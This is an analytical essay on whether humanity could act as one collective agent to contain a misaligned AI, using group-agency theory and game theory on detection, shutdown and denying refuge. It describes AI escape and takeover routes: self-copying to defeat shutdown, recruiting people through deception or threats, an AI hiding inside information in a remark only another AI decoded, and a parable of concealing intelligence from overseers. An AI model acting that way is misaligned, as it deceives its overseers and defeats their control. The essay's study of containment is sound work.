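# Could humanity act as one against a misaligned AI? Collective intelligence and collective agency

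## The argument that civilization could outmatch an AI, and its missing premise

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, whether or not its members share an aim. Markets and scientific disciplines have it. Thousands of people who have never met, and who may want different things, can develop a vaccine that none of them could have made alone. Collective agency is the ability of a group to form a common aim and judgement and to act on them as one. A country with excellent epidemiologists may still lack it if people can't agree on what to do about an epidemic. Collective agency comes in degrees, and a group can have it on one issue and lack it on another.

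The distinction between collective intelligence and collective agency matters in a dispute about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Many researchers worry about such systems. Containment means detecting a misaligned system once it exists, limiting what it can reach, and shutting it down or holding it in check. Some writers are reassured that even a machine that outsmarted any individual would still have the rest of civilization against it, since no individual built the power grid or the internet. Civilization plainly has collective intelligence, but the argument also assumes that it would use that intelligence against the machine, which is a question about collective agency.

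### Bostrom's terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he describes three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, as humans are smarter than chimpanzees or elephants.

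According to Bostrom, groups do best at problems that split into parts people can solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle. They gain much less on tasks that are hard to split. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

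To show how loosely integrated a collective superintelligence could be, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication and coordination technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them live there at once, and science advances rapidly. Bostrom doesn't give MegaEarth a government, a shared plan or even peace. His definition covers problem-solving but not wisdom, so he adds that an organization could be superb at inventing technologies and running businesses and still fail to take the precautions that would keep it from destroying itself. Present-day humanity doesn't meet the definition, because he defines collective superintelligence relative to what groups can do now, so writers who call civilization a superintelligence are using the word more loosely.

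To take over, an AI would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, points out that the lead needed depends on the holder's situation: technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler has to be safe from later attacks. The lead needed also depends on how well the opponents are organized, since one too small to overcome humanity acting together might be enough against a less organized humanity.

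### The reassuring argument

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. "Superintelligence is already all around us," he told an audience at Harvard on 19 November 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He named corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which have capabilities that individuals lack. Another of his examples was Kaizen, the Japanese production system, in which factories gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider process so that they could improve their own step. Weyl was criticizing the habit of building AI systems apart from people, and he did not claim that an AI in conflict with civilization would lose.

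*WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a Foresight Institute chapter on how society should absorb AI, comes closer to that claim. It argues that civilization "is already a superintelligence that is aligned with human interests". The chapter considers civilization superintelligent because it combines the abilities of people and institutions, and aligned because it increasingly favours voluntary exchanges that leave each party better off by its own standards. New AIs would enter as small players, and all the other players would hold each one in check. The chapter quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who drew a comparison with human criminals and said that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements".

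François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, reached a similar position from a different question. His 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI would set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that human intelligence is "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". He argued that a clever person raised in the jungle achieves very little, that people with extreme IQs do not take over the world, and that only billions of brains working over many generations could produce a superhuman AI. If one part of a system did begin to improve itself quickly, he expected "antagonistic processes" to arise and squash it.

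AI Impacts, which holds the argument with reservations, gives the fullest statement of it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The paper compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of the twenty-first century. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, because he has other people's accumulated knowledge and far better ways to coordinate. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, among them. By this argument, anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to outdo such a project is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". The AI would also depend on society for rights, positions and money, and its human rivals would have AI tools of their own.

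None of these authors sets out the inference to containment in full. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Most of what humans can do comes from civilization, with its stored knowledge, division of labour and institutions; any one person's intelligence adds very little.
2. An AI that sought control against people's wishes would have to overcome civilization, and not one person.
3. An AI somewhat above the level of an individual human is much less capable than civilization.
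4. Therefore such an AI would lose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed the comparison of strength in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Civilization had built up its knowledge of Go over a very long time, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. Garry Kasparov once won a single game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. "Humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently," Yudkowsky concluded. Both examples are board games, which are among the tasks least suited to many minds working in parallel, so they tell us less about building weapons or defending networks. Kasparov's opponents shared the same aim and lost because they pooled their thinking poorly.

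AI Impacts also concedes that AI systems are probably better than humans at taking in information and coordinating, and that a large set of them might together outperform a large number of people. The argument therefore works best for one or a few systems modestly above human level.

### What has to be true for civilization to win

Even for such a system, civilization's superior ability does not imply that the AI would be defeated. A crowd is much stronger than a pickpocket, but pickpockets can still steal in crowds because the people in them do not act together. The argument also has to assume that people would use civilization's abilities jointly against the AI. Chollet writes that antagonistic processes "arise", but he does not say who would start them.

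The Foresight Institute has a serious answer to this. Its chapter recommends a system in which the defenders never have to agree on any one thing. Banks protect their accounts, companies their servers and states their territory, each for its own reasons, so an intruder meets resistance from all of them without anyone having planned it. Such a civilization has no headquarters for an AI to capture, and if one defender is defeated, the next is still in place. This may be enough for a good part of containment. The missing premise should therefore be that enough of civilization's abilities are in fact used against the AI, with joint action wherever separate resistance falls short. That does not require a world government or even a common plan.

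Separate resistance also requires that the AI stay a small player among many and that the others notice when it misbehaves. The Foresight Institute is itself uneasy about the second condition. It thinks much of the stability of human society depends on people's limited ability to fake their motives, a limit machines may not share. It cites an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI giving investment advice had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. The AI hid the news in a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human readers missed the message, but a second AI decoded it.

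Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008) depicts a civilization that fully meets the premise. The stars begin to change brightness, one per second, in a pattern that carries data, and almost all of Earth's brainpower goes into decoding it. The average IQ is 140, and the transmissions arrive ten years apart. Physicists and cryptographers develop rival theories. To avoid fooling themselves, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows of the data and check whether the students' models predict the remaining 224. Humanity eventually works out that its universe is a simulation and that the senders are slow and not very bright. It hides its intelligence, studies the senders' psychology, persuades them to grant internet access, and pays an unsuspecting person to mix vials that arrive in the mail, which produces self-assembling machines. All this takes half a billion years for humanity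 but only three days for the senders.

In the parable the humans stand for an AI and the aliens for present-day humanity, and Yudkowsky's point was how much a fast mind can infer from little data. He also had to assume that humanity would stay politically united. Competing research groups decode the signal in the story, which takes only collective intelligence, but deceiving the aliens takes extreme collective agency. In half a billion years no government, sect or lone physicist tips off the aliens, strikes a private bargain with them or tampers with the simulation. Yudkowsky eases the difficulty by leaving Earth to a crew of nine clones, known to work well together, while most of the species lies frozen. The aliens could presumably have stopped the simulation at any time, but they didn't because they never suspected anything.

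### Four ways the premise can fail

The senders had abilities that went unused, and large organizations are prone to the same problem. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments move slowly compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but the company applied its own intelligence months or years earlier, when it designed the procedures. When something happens fast and no procedure covers it, the organization's response is for the moment only about as intelligent as the employees on duty. A group's abilities can also go unused when its members don't know what the others know. Weyl put great weight on common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes" every onlooker sees that the emperor is naked, but nothing happens until a child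 laughs. Weyl thinks that censorship in China and polarizing social media in the West both erode common knowledge.

People may also see the danger and have what others need, but withhold it. During the Second World War, Britain hid from the Soviet Union, its ally, that it had broken the German Enigma code, and the United States hid the atomic bomb project from the Soviets too. Distrust can also lead people to refuse what they are offered. At the 1986 Reykjavík summit, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology, but Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse. A company that has found a dangerous flaw in its own model, or a state that has found a way to detect such flaws in everyone's models, would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

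Rivalry is worse than silence because fighting one another uses up the abilities people need to contain an AI. The Foresight Institute describes how this could happen. If one military power believes that another will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, it has an interest in striking first, even if no such AI exists or is possible.

Finally, civilization's abilities can serve the AI. In the reassuring argument's own example, Bob gets his drinks from across the ocean because the growers, shippers and shops will deal with anyone who pays, and AI Impacts describes technology as a shared bounty "purchasable by anyone". An AI with money, or with a human partner who has some, could buy from the same suppliers. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, suggests that AIs might use deception, threats or genuine promises to recruit people who would rent servers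 and acquire property for them. AI Impacts offers a partial reply, which is that humans decide what an AI may own and do, and its earnings may well go to its owners. That holds only while the owners know what their system is doing and keep others from helping it. People who help the AI also shift the balance more than people who do nothing, because they add to the AI's strength as well as reducing humanity's.

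### An AI that could defeat everyone together

Some possible AIs would win however well humanity cooperated. Bostrom thinks there may be problems that a quality superintelligence could solve but no group of ordinary humans could, however large. Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from 1517 who saw the design would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody knew then. An AI with that kind of lead could use strategies that its opponents would not recognize as strategies, and cooperating would help them little.

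The distinction between collective intelligence and collective agency therefore matters only for AIs in a middle range of capability, where the outcome depends on whether people act together. Civilization would stop weaker AIs even while divided and slow, and stronger AIs would beat humanity even if it acted in perfect concert. Estimates of the upper limit of this range differ widely. Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than humans could succeed "against the combined forces of the entire world" if they were numerous and coordinated enough, which would mean that AIs could reach the upper limit without being smarter than people. AI Impacts expects the balance to shift more slowly, partly because people keep acquiring AI tools and so become harder to surpass.

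## What makes a group of people or states a single agent

Philosophers generally call something an agent if it pursues aims based on what it takes to be true. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can be agents in their own right. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes their three conditions, which are necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. A group must have representational states, which function as beliefs; motivational states, which function as desires; and the ability to process both and act on them. A group can meet these conditions without being conscious, and its members need not personally share its beliefs.

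The conditions for agency are easy to meet. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a robot that sets fallen glasses and bottles upright on a table. It has a single aim, but it detects which objects are lying down and adjusts to their size, shape and position. Pettit doesn't count a sunflower that turns with the sun as an agent, because it copes with so little variation.

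The ability to cope with variation also separates a group agent from people who merely act together. Suppose strangers on a beach see a child drowning, form a chain into the water and save her. They have acted jointly, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent. Nothing in how they are organized determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations. It also has a settled way of revising its beliefs and plans, which survives changes of staff and keeps its conduct coherent over time. Engineers from rival companies who improvise a response to one runaway AI system would be like the people on the beach. They might succeed, but we could infer little from that about how they would handle the next case.

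Pettit requires only that members of a group agent knowingly go along with their roles, which they may do because every alternative is worse. This lets the group make promises that others have reason to believe. A person who fails to act on a declared intention can say she misjudged her own mind, but a group can't, because its intention is whatever its authorized spokesperson declares it to be. If the group pledges to act, it also gives up the excuse of having changed its mind. A state that gives up an advantage in AI in return for protection by others would need a partner that can commit itself in this way.

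### Three governments and a shutdown

Majority voting, the obvious way for a group to form beliefs and make decisions, can fail even when every voter is reasonable. The discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit put at the centre of their theory, shows how. Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, thought that a majority could guide a group just as a single ruler could.

Suppose three governments must decide whether to shut down an AI system that runs in data centres in all three countries. They agree that they should shut it down if and only if the system is hostile and a shutdown would work. Government A believes both. B believes the system is hostile but thinks it has already copied itself elsewhere, so a shutdown would fail. C believes a shutdown would work but thinks the system has only malfunctioned.

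| | Is the system hostile? | Would a shutdown work? | Shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each government's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Most governments hold that the system is hostile, and most hold that a shutdown would work, yet most reject the shutdown that their own rule then requires.

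Changing how the votes are counted would not help. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for deciding logically connected questions can do all of the following: accept any consistent views the members may hold, give the members equal weight, decide each question by the same rule using only the members' answers to that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Pettit adds that later results extend the problem to roughly every procedure that builds the group's view issue by issue from its members' views.

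To reach a consistent position, the group has to give up the principle that its answer to each question matches the majority's. The three governments have four consistent positions to choose from. They can accept both factual claims and shut the system down, which overrides the majority on the shutdown. They can leave it running and deny only that it is hostile, or leave it running and deny only that a shutdown would work. Each of these overrides the majority on one factual question. They can also leave it running and deny both claims, which overrides the majority on both factual questions.

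Different procedures lead to different positions. If the governments vote only on the facts and apply their rule to the results, they will shut the system down against the wishes of two of the three. If they vote only on the shutdown, they will leave the system running, but they will have no agreed reason for doing so and no agreed basis for deciding the next question, such as whether to cut the system off from the internet. Pettit suggests a straw vote, in which the members vote on one issue at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. When they find a conflict, they discuss which vote to reject. They could also have a committee do the checking, or have it draw up the consistent positions for the members to choose from.

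All of these procedures are harder to use in an emergency. Governments that have not chosen one beforehand will know which outcome each favours, so their argument about the shutdown will become an argument about how to vote. Discussion takes time, and Pettit concedes that members may refuse to revise their votes and that the group may then fall apart. Voting on the facts is quicker, but B would then have to switch off data centres on its own territory for a shutdown it considers useless, and C would have to do the same for one it considers unjustified. The dilemma can arise even among governments that are honest and want the same thing, and incentives to hold back would make matters worse.

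### Agency as predictability

List and Pettit define group agency by what goes on inside a group, whereas Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define it by the group's behaviour. They count a group as a collective agent if its behaviour can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They mainly worry that several simple AI systems might form one agent without anyone intending it, but the definition applies equally to groups of people or countries. It doesn't require a leader, so an improvising jazz ensemble could qualify.

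The exact definition uses two causal models of the same situation. The detailed model contains a decision for every member. The coarse model replaces the members with one decision-maker who has one set of preferences. Researchers change something in the detailed model, such as what some members want, and work out what the group then does. They also translate the change into the coarse model and work out what the single decision-maker would do. If the two results match for every change considered, the group can be modelled as one agent. If they match only roughly, the size of the error indicates how far the group is from being a single agent.

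Anything counts as an agent under this definition if we suppose it is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes with circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members never respond to anything around them cannot be a non-trivial agent.

They tried the approach on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility has the form

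*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total for all five. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second is a cost that rises with the country's own pollution, and the third is the harm done by the total. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might do, and computed how much each country would then pollute. Using 1,000 such changes, they trained a neural network to translate the citizens' preferences into those of five imaginary national agents. They tested its predictions on another 500 changes. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay where it was before the change.

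They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country picks the level of pollution that maximizes its citizens' combined utility. Under median voting, the country follows the middle vote. Under the random-dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The errors below are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed across the five countries.

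| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Change from baseline | 95.0% lower | 88.6% lower | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was almost guaranteed, since adding up utilities of this form gives a national utility of the same form. The median-voting result is more informative, because a country that follows its middle vote need not behave like a single agent. Under the random-dictator rule, the predictions were worse than the baseline, partly because the draw itself is unpredictable. But the failure also fits List and Pettit's demand for coherence, since the country's aims change with every draw even though each dictator has definite aims. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism, so the figures are not estimates for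 real countries.

The agents in this simulation are the countries. No agent chooses the total pollution, which is the sum of what they all do. Take five identical countries with *a* and *b* equal to 1 and *d* equal to 0.1. If each does what is best for itself given what the others do, total pollution is about 1.67. A single agent that cared equally about all five would choose about 0.71, and every country would be better off. Five well-organized countries can therefore produce a result that none of them wants. The danger from AI systems also depends on what many companies and states decide separately, so better organization within each of them would not necessarily reduce it.

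A common aim doesn't guarantee unity either. In another example from the paper, two agents receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent making both choices would always pick option 1. Two separate agents can get stuck on option 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They would act as one if each chose expecting the other to adapt to its choice. Governments that all want a dangerous system shut down could get stuck the same way, each keeping to a weaker measure because the others do.

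### From firms to humanity

In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, her book on which groups can have moral duties, the philosopher Stephanie Collins distinguishes three types of group by how they make decisions. A collective has its own decision-making procedure, which it operates more or less rationally and which can take moral considerations into account. Its members are committed to abiding by the results, though they sometimes break that commitment. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing it. Every other group is a combination, such as the people who happen to be walking down a street at a particular moment, an example Gendreau (2020) gives in a review of the book.

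Collins uses "coalition" more narrowly than usual. Ordinarily, parties form a coalition if they act together for a purpose while each keeps its own aims and can leave. Such parties may well have set up a joint procedure, in which case Collins would call them a collective rather than a coalition.

Collins counts firms and states as collectives. British voters, ministers and judges all contribute to what the United Kingdom decides, but Parliament and the Cabinet combine their views by methods that nobody uses for private decisions. A biology teacher who rejects evolution still teaches it if it is in the curriculum, and any explanation of why has to mention the state. Collins even counts dictatorships, which List and Pettit exclude.

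Collins, in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, lists NATO among the clearest cases of an agent made up of states. She thinks less formal groups can qualify too, such as states working together on an invasion, just as friends at the beach can if they talk until they agree on lunch. She classes states that want to see democracy spread as a coalition, a different type of group whose members share a goal. She denies that democratic states as such are a coalition, because each may want only its own democracy to survive, in the same way that two tennis players who each want to win don't have the same goal. Governments that all say they want control over dangerous AI may not share a goal either, if each wants the control to be its own.

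Scholars disagree about whether the United Nations is an agent. Chris Brown, one of the sceptics Collins discusses, argues that the Security Council's members vote according to their interests and that vetoes often leave it unable to act. Gareth Evans points out that international organizations depend on their member states to make decisions and carry them out. Collins replies that individuals are similarly limited, since they depend on their future selves to carry out what they decide, and that even a powerful state can't be sure of getting the decision it wants. This may be enough to show that the Security Council can deserve blame, which is her concern, but it is less reassuring about containment. Even if the Council is an agent, a permanent member that hosted a dangerous system could veto an order to shut it down.

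Humanity is a combination. *Precis of Group Duties*, Collins's summary of the book, gives humankind as her example. She accepts that combinations have abilities, but they cannot make decisions. The civilization in the reassuring argument may likewise be able to defeat an AI somewhat above human level, but it has no way of deciding to do so.

Humanity also can't simply decide to organize itself, because a group that isn't yet an agent can't act to make itself one. Collins makes this point about "the affluent", whom some philosophers hold responsible for forming an organization to relieve poverty. Particular people or states therefore have to begin the organizing.

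### An agent for one purpose

One reply to the claim that humanity is not an agent is that agency comes in degrees and that people can build it for a single purpose. Collins disputes that agency comes in degrees. She considers her three types of group (combinations, coalitions and collectives) different in kind because no single scale runs from one to the next, though she grants that a protest movement may gradually pass through all three. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, argues that the three types are too rigid and should be more fluid. Gendreau doubts that Collins has made clear how committed members must be to a procedure, or how much they must know about it.

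Even if a group either has a procedure or lacks one, there is still room for degrees, because the procedure may cover one issue or many, and the members may follow it faithfully or only now and then. Collins accepts that there is room for degrees, since her summary allows for collectives that last a few minutes and exist for one task. Pettit also allows for agents with a single goal, provided they can pursue it in varied circumstances.

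The eradication of smallpox is a good test of whether states can act as a single agent. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 to the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), which adopted the goal a year later. Progress was slow until 1967, when the WHO began an intensified programme. Countries reported about 131,000 cases that year, but later estimates put the true number at 10 to 15 million, so the programme had to improve reporting as well as vaccinate. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. Where mass vaccination didn't stop the disease, health workers looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

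The smallpox programme went much further than a beach rescue, keeping the same goal for two decades, gathering its own information and changing its methods when they failed. Someone who treated the participating states as one agent trying to eradicate smallpox could have predicted much of what they did about the disease. As Collins notes, the WHO makes decisions by majority, so one unwilling state could not veto the goal.

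Strictly speaking, though, the agent was the WHO together with the national health services that worked with it. Most people contributed only by accepting a vaccination, and many didn't do even that. The unity was also limited to the task of eradication. While the Soviet Union was donating vaccine, it was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. Since eradication, the World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed destroying the last known stocks of the virus, which are in the United States and Russia.

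The eradication of smallpox shows that humanity can act as one, if acting through a common organization counts. It doesn't show that humanity could do so against an opponent that plans. A virus can't follow the negotiations, forge evidence or offer one government better terms than the others. The benefits of eradication were also plain to every country, and the campaign could succeed despite starting slowly and taking 21 years. People facing a misaligned AI that acts within days would have to rely on procedures that already exist.

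### Three tests for a response

On any account of agency, three tests help establish how far people acted as one in response to an AI system. They measure collective agency rather than success, since separate defences may be enough to stop a weak system.

One test is whether the participants share information. Everyone whose cooperation the response requires needs the evidence about what the system did, and needs to know that the others have it too. If three companies each hold a third of the evidence, they may together have enough to recognize a hostile system without any of them recognizing it. If one company has all the evidence but tells nobody, the others are just as ignorant.

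Another test of whether a group is a single agent is whether its members made a shared decision. This requires a procedure that produces one consistent answer, and members must treat that answer as settling the matter even if they voted against it. Two companies that pause work on the same day, each for its own reasons, have made two decisions. One way to check is to ask what either company would have done if the other had carried on.

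The remaining test is whether the members do what the decision requires because the group decided it, and keep doing so when it becomes a burden. They also have to adapt to new circumstances. If the system reappears in a country that nobody had considered, a group agent can apply its decision there without negotiating everything again. If governments sign a joint order to shut a system down and then each waits for another to begin, they have made a shared decision but have not acted on it.

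## Which containment tasks need joint action, and what holds it back

Some parts of containment need much less unity than others. One engineer can discover that an AI system has copied itself to an outside server, but keeping the system off every server in the world would take the cooperation of almost everyone who owns one. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer offered a way to sort such tasks, according to how the separate efforts of a community's members combine into a result they all share.

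Economists had usually assumed that the efforts add up, as when households give money to a lifeboat service. Hirshleifer drew attention to other possibilities. Suppose that farmers on a low-lying island each maintain the sea wall along their own land. The whole island is only as safe as the lowest stretch of wall, so this is a weakest-link task, which fails if any one participant fails. Now suppose that several laboratories are looking for a cure for the same disease. Patients need only one cure, so this is a best-shot task, which succeeds if any one participant succeeds. If the participants' efforts are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the shared result is their sum in the lifeboat case, their minimum in the sea-wall case and their maximum in the laboratory case.

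The main tasks of containment can be sorted in the same way.

| Task | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a misaligned system | Best shot | One sound discovery is enough |
| Warning others | Best shot to send, but not to act on | Anyone can raise the alarm, but the others have to believe it |
| Shutting down a known data centre | Best shot | The operator, the host state or a capable rival could each do it |
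| Reducing an AI's money and computing power | Sum | Every server withdrawn slows it a little |
| Denying an AI any refuge | Weakest link | One willing host is enough |
| Refraining from building a dangerous system | Weakest link | One developer who goes ahead is enough |

Circumstances can change a task's type. Detection is no longer a best-shot task if the evidence needed to recognize the problem is split among several companies. One determined party may be able to shut down a single data centre, but if the system runs in three and can rebuild itself from any of them, someone has to shut down all three. The number of links also depends on the hardware the AI needs. A system that needs tens of thousands of specialized chips can hide only where there are such chips, which rules out most countries, while one that can run on a few rented machines could hide almost anywhere.

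Refraining from building dangerous AI is a weakest-link task if a single such system could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition makes this restraint especially hard. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He imagines companies replacing the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Their AIs have more options and so tend to do better, and companies that don't follow lose ground. If he is right, restraint by a careful majority would change who builds the dangerous system without preventing it from being built. But his argument depends on competition rewarding such systems, and he discusses regulation and other institutions that could counteract that pressure.

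### The odds with many participants

A weakest-link task becomes much harder as the number of participants grows, even if each is very reliable. Suppose each of 190 states independently has a 0.99 probability of refusing to shelter an AI system. The probability that they all refuse is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 0.15. To raise it to 0.95, each state would have to refuse with probability 0.9997. States would also have to keep refusing. If each state's probability of refusing throughout any given year were 0.999, the probability that they all refused would be about 0.83 for one year, but only about 0.15 for ten years in a row.

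Adding actors raises the chance of success in a best-shot task. If five actors each have an independent, even chance of detecting the AI, the probability that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. None of them has to be very good at detection or coordinate with the others beforehand.

These calculations assume that the participants are independent, so that one's success or failure doesn't affect the others' chances. But the five detectors might all rely on the same monitoring software. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a flaw in the software causes all five to miss the AI, and that otherwise each detects it with probability 0.625. Each detector still has a 0.5 chance of success, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls from 0.97 to 0.79. If their results always agreed, it would fall to 0.5, the same as for a single detector.

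However, some kinds of dependence help among states that might offer refuge. If all 190 followed a single state that refuses with probability 0.99, the probability that they all refuse would also be 0.99. Treaties and shared standards are meant to create this kind of dependence.

An adversary would make both tasks harder. It could look for the government most likely to accept, offer payment, and use what it learned from each refusal to improve the next offer. It could also study the detectors and do only what all of them would miss. The 0.15 figure may therefore be too high, and the 0.97 figure almost certainly is, unless the defenders can hide their methods or keep changing them.

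### Free-riding

People may leave even an easy task undone if each hopes that someone else will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that make this likely: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on how much the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than they gain, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. A country that pays for worldwide monitoring of AI systems may be in this position, since every other country would share the protection without paying.

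The temptation to free-ride depends on the type of task. Maintaining a sea wall is a weakest-link task. A farmer who neglects his part of the wall floods his own land along with everyone else's, so he gains nothing by leaving the work to his neighbours. Finding a cure is a best-shot task, and a laboratory that expects another to succeed can save its money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in an experiment where players moved in sequence. As theory predicts, free-riding was least common in weakest-link tasks and most common in best-shot tasks. Hirshleifer thought this could help explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

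So the tasks that depend least on unity are also the ones people are most tempted to leave to others. The volunteer's dilemma, a standard game, shows how badly this can turn out. Everyone benefits if at least one player acts, but those who act give up part of their benefit, and the players choose without knowing what the others will do. Suppose they give up a fifth. If all players use the same strategy and none can gain by changing theirs alone, each acts with a probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. With *n* players, the probability that nobody acts is then 0.2 raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 0.04 for two players, 0.13 for five and 0.17 for ten. Adding players makes it more likely that nobody acts, because each relies more on the rest.

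Free-riding matters less when defenders are also protecting something of their own, as banks are in the Foresight Institute's account of defenders resisting separately. But banks have much less reason to look for signs that an AI is secretly renting servers abroad, or to publish what they find, since publishing may embarrass them and help their competitors.

### The fear of joining alone

In weakest-link tasks, by contrast, participants may want to do their part but hold back because they doubt that the others will do theirs. Game theorists study this problem with the stag hunt, a game in which joint action is best for everyone, but anyone who acts without the others does worse than by holding back. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare.

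Suppose ten states could together close every data centre in which a misaligned system might run. If all ten join, each gains 10. If any state holds back, those that join get 0, because they have closed their own data centres while the system survives elsewhere. A state that holds back gets 4 whatever the others do. A state that expects the other nine to join therefore has no reason to cheat, since it would get 4 instead of 10.

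If each of the others joins with probability *p*, independently of the rest, all nine join with probability *p*⁹. Joining therefore brings 10*p*⁹ on average, while holding back brings 4. Joining is better only if *p*⁹ exceeds 0.4, which requires *p* to be above about 0.90. A government that is 85 per cent confident in each of the others should hold back, even though all ten want the same outcome. The required confidence would be only 0.40 with two states, but above 0.99 with 190.

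One remedy is an agreement that works without all ten states. If eight are enough and the states that stay out still get 4, the required confidence falls from 0.90 to about 0.68. But in practice, states that stay out would probably share in the safety the other eight provide, so free-riding would return. Another remedy is a treaty that takes effect only once all ten have ratified it, so that no state closes its data centres until the others have committed. A state then risks little by ratifying, provided it can verify that the others close theirs too.

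### Agreeing on terms

The states would also have to decide what the treaty should contain, which the stag hunt leaves out. The political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that games in which each state only chooses whether to cooperate are poor models of what leaders face. There are almost always many ways to write an agreement. Each may be better for everyone than no agreement, but the parties rank them differently, so they have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce anything.

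Governments might all prefer any joint shutdown of an AI system to none and still disagree about whose data centres should close first, who should inspect them, who should pay the owners and whether anyone may keep a copy of the system for research. Fearon stresses that bargaining takes time, since parties hold out in the hope that others will give way, and that each party usually knows more about its own limits than the others do. This gives parties a reason to bluff. A government badly frightened by an AI system may pretend to be calm, because others could exploit its fear to get better terms. Bargaining can then hide how seriously each government takes the danger, which the others need to know to judge whether it will act.

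Fearon also argues that when states expect to deal with one another for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but may take longer to reach. In his model, states first bargain over an agreement and then play a repeated game in which they are tempted to break it. Political scientists had already argued that states can enforce an agreement by threatening to retaliate against cheats, as long as they expect to keep dealing with one another and care enough about the future. For example, each of two powers leaves the other's spy satellites alone because it wants to keep its own. But a long future also makes good terms more valuable, so states have more reason to hold out for them.

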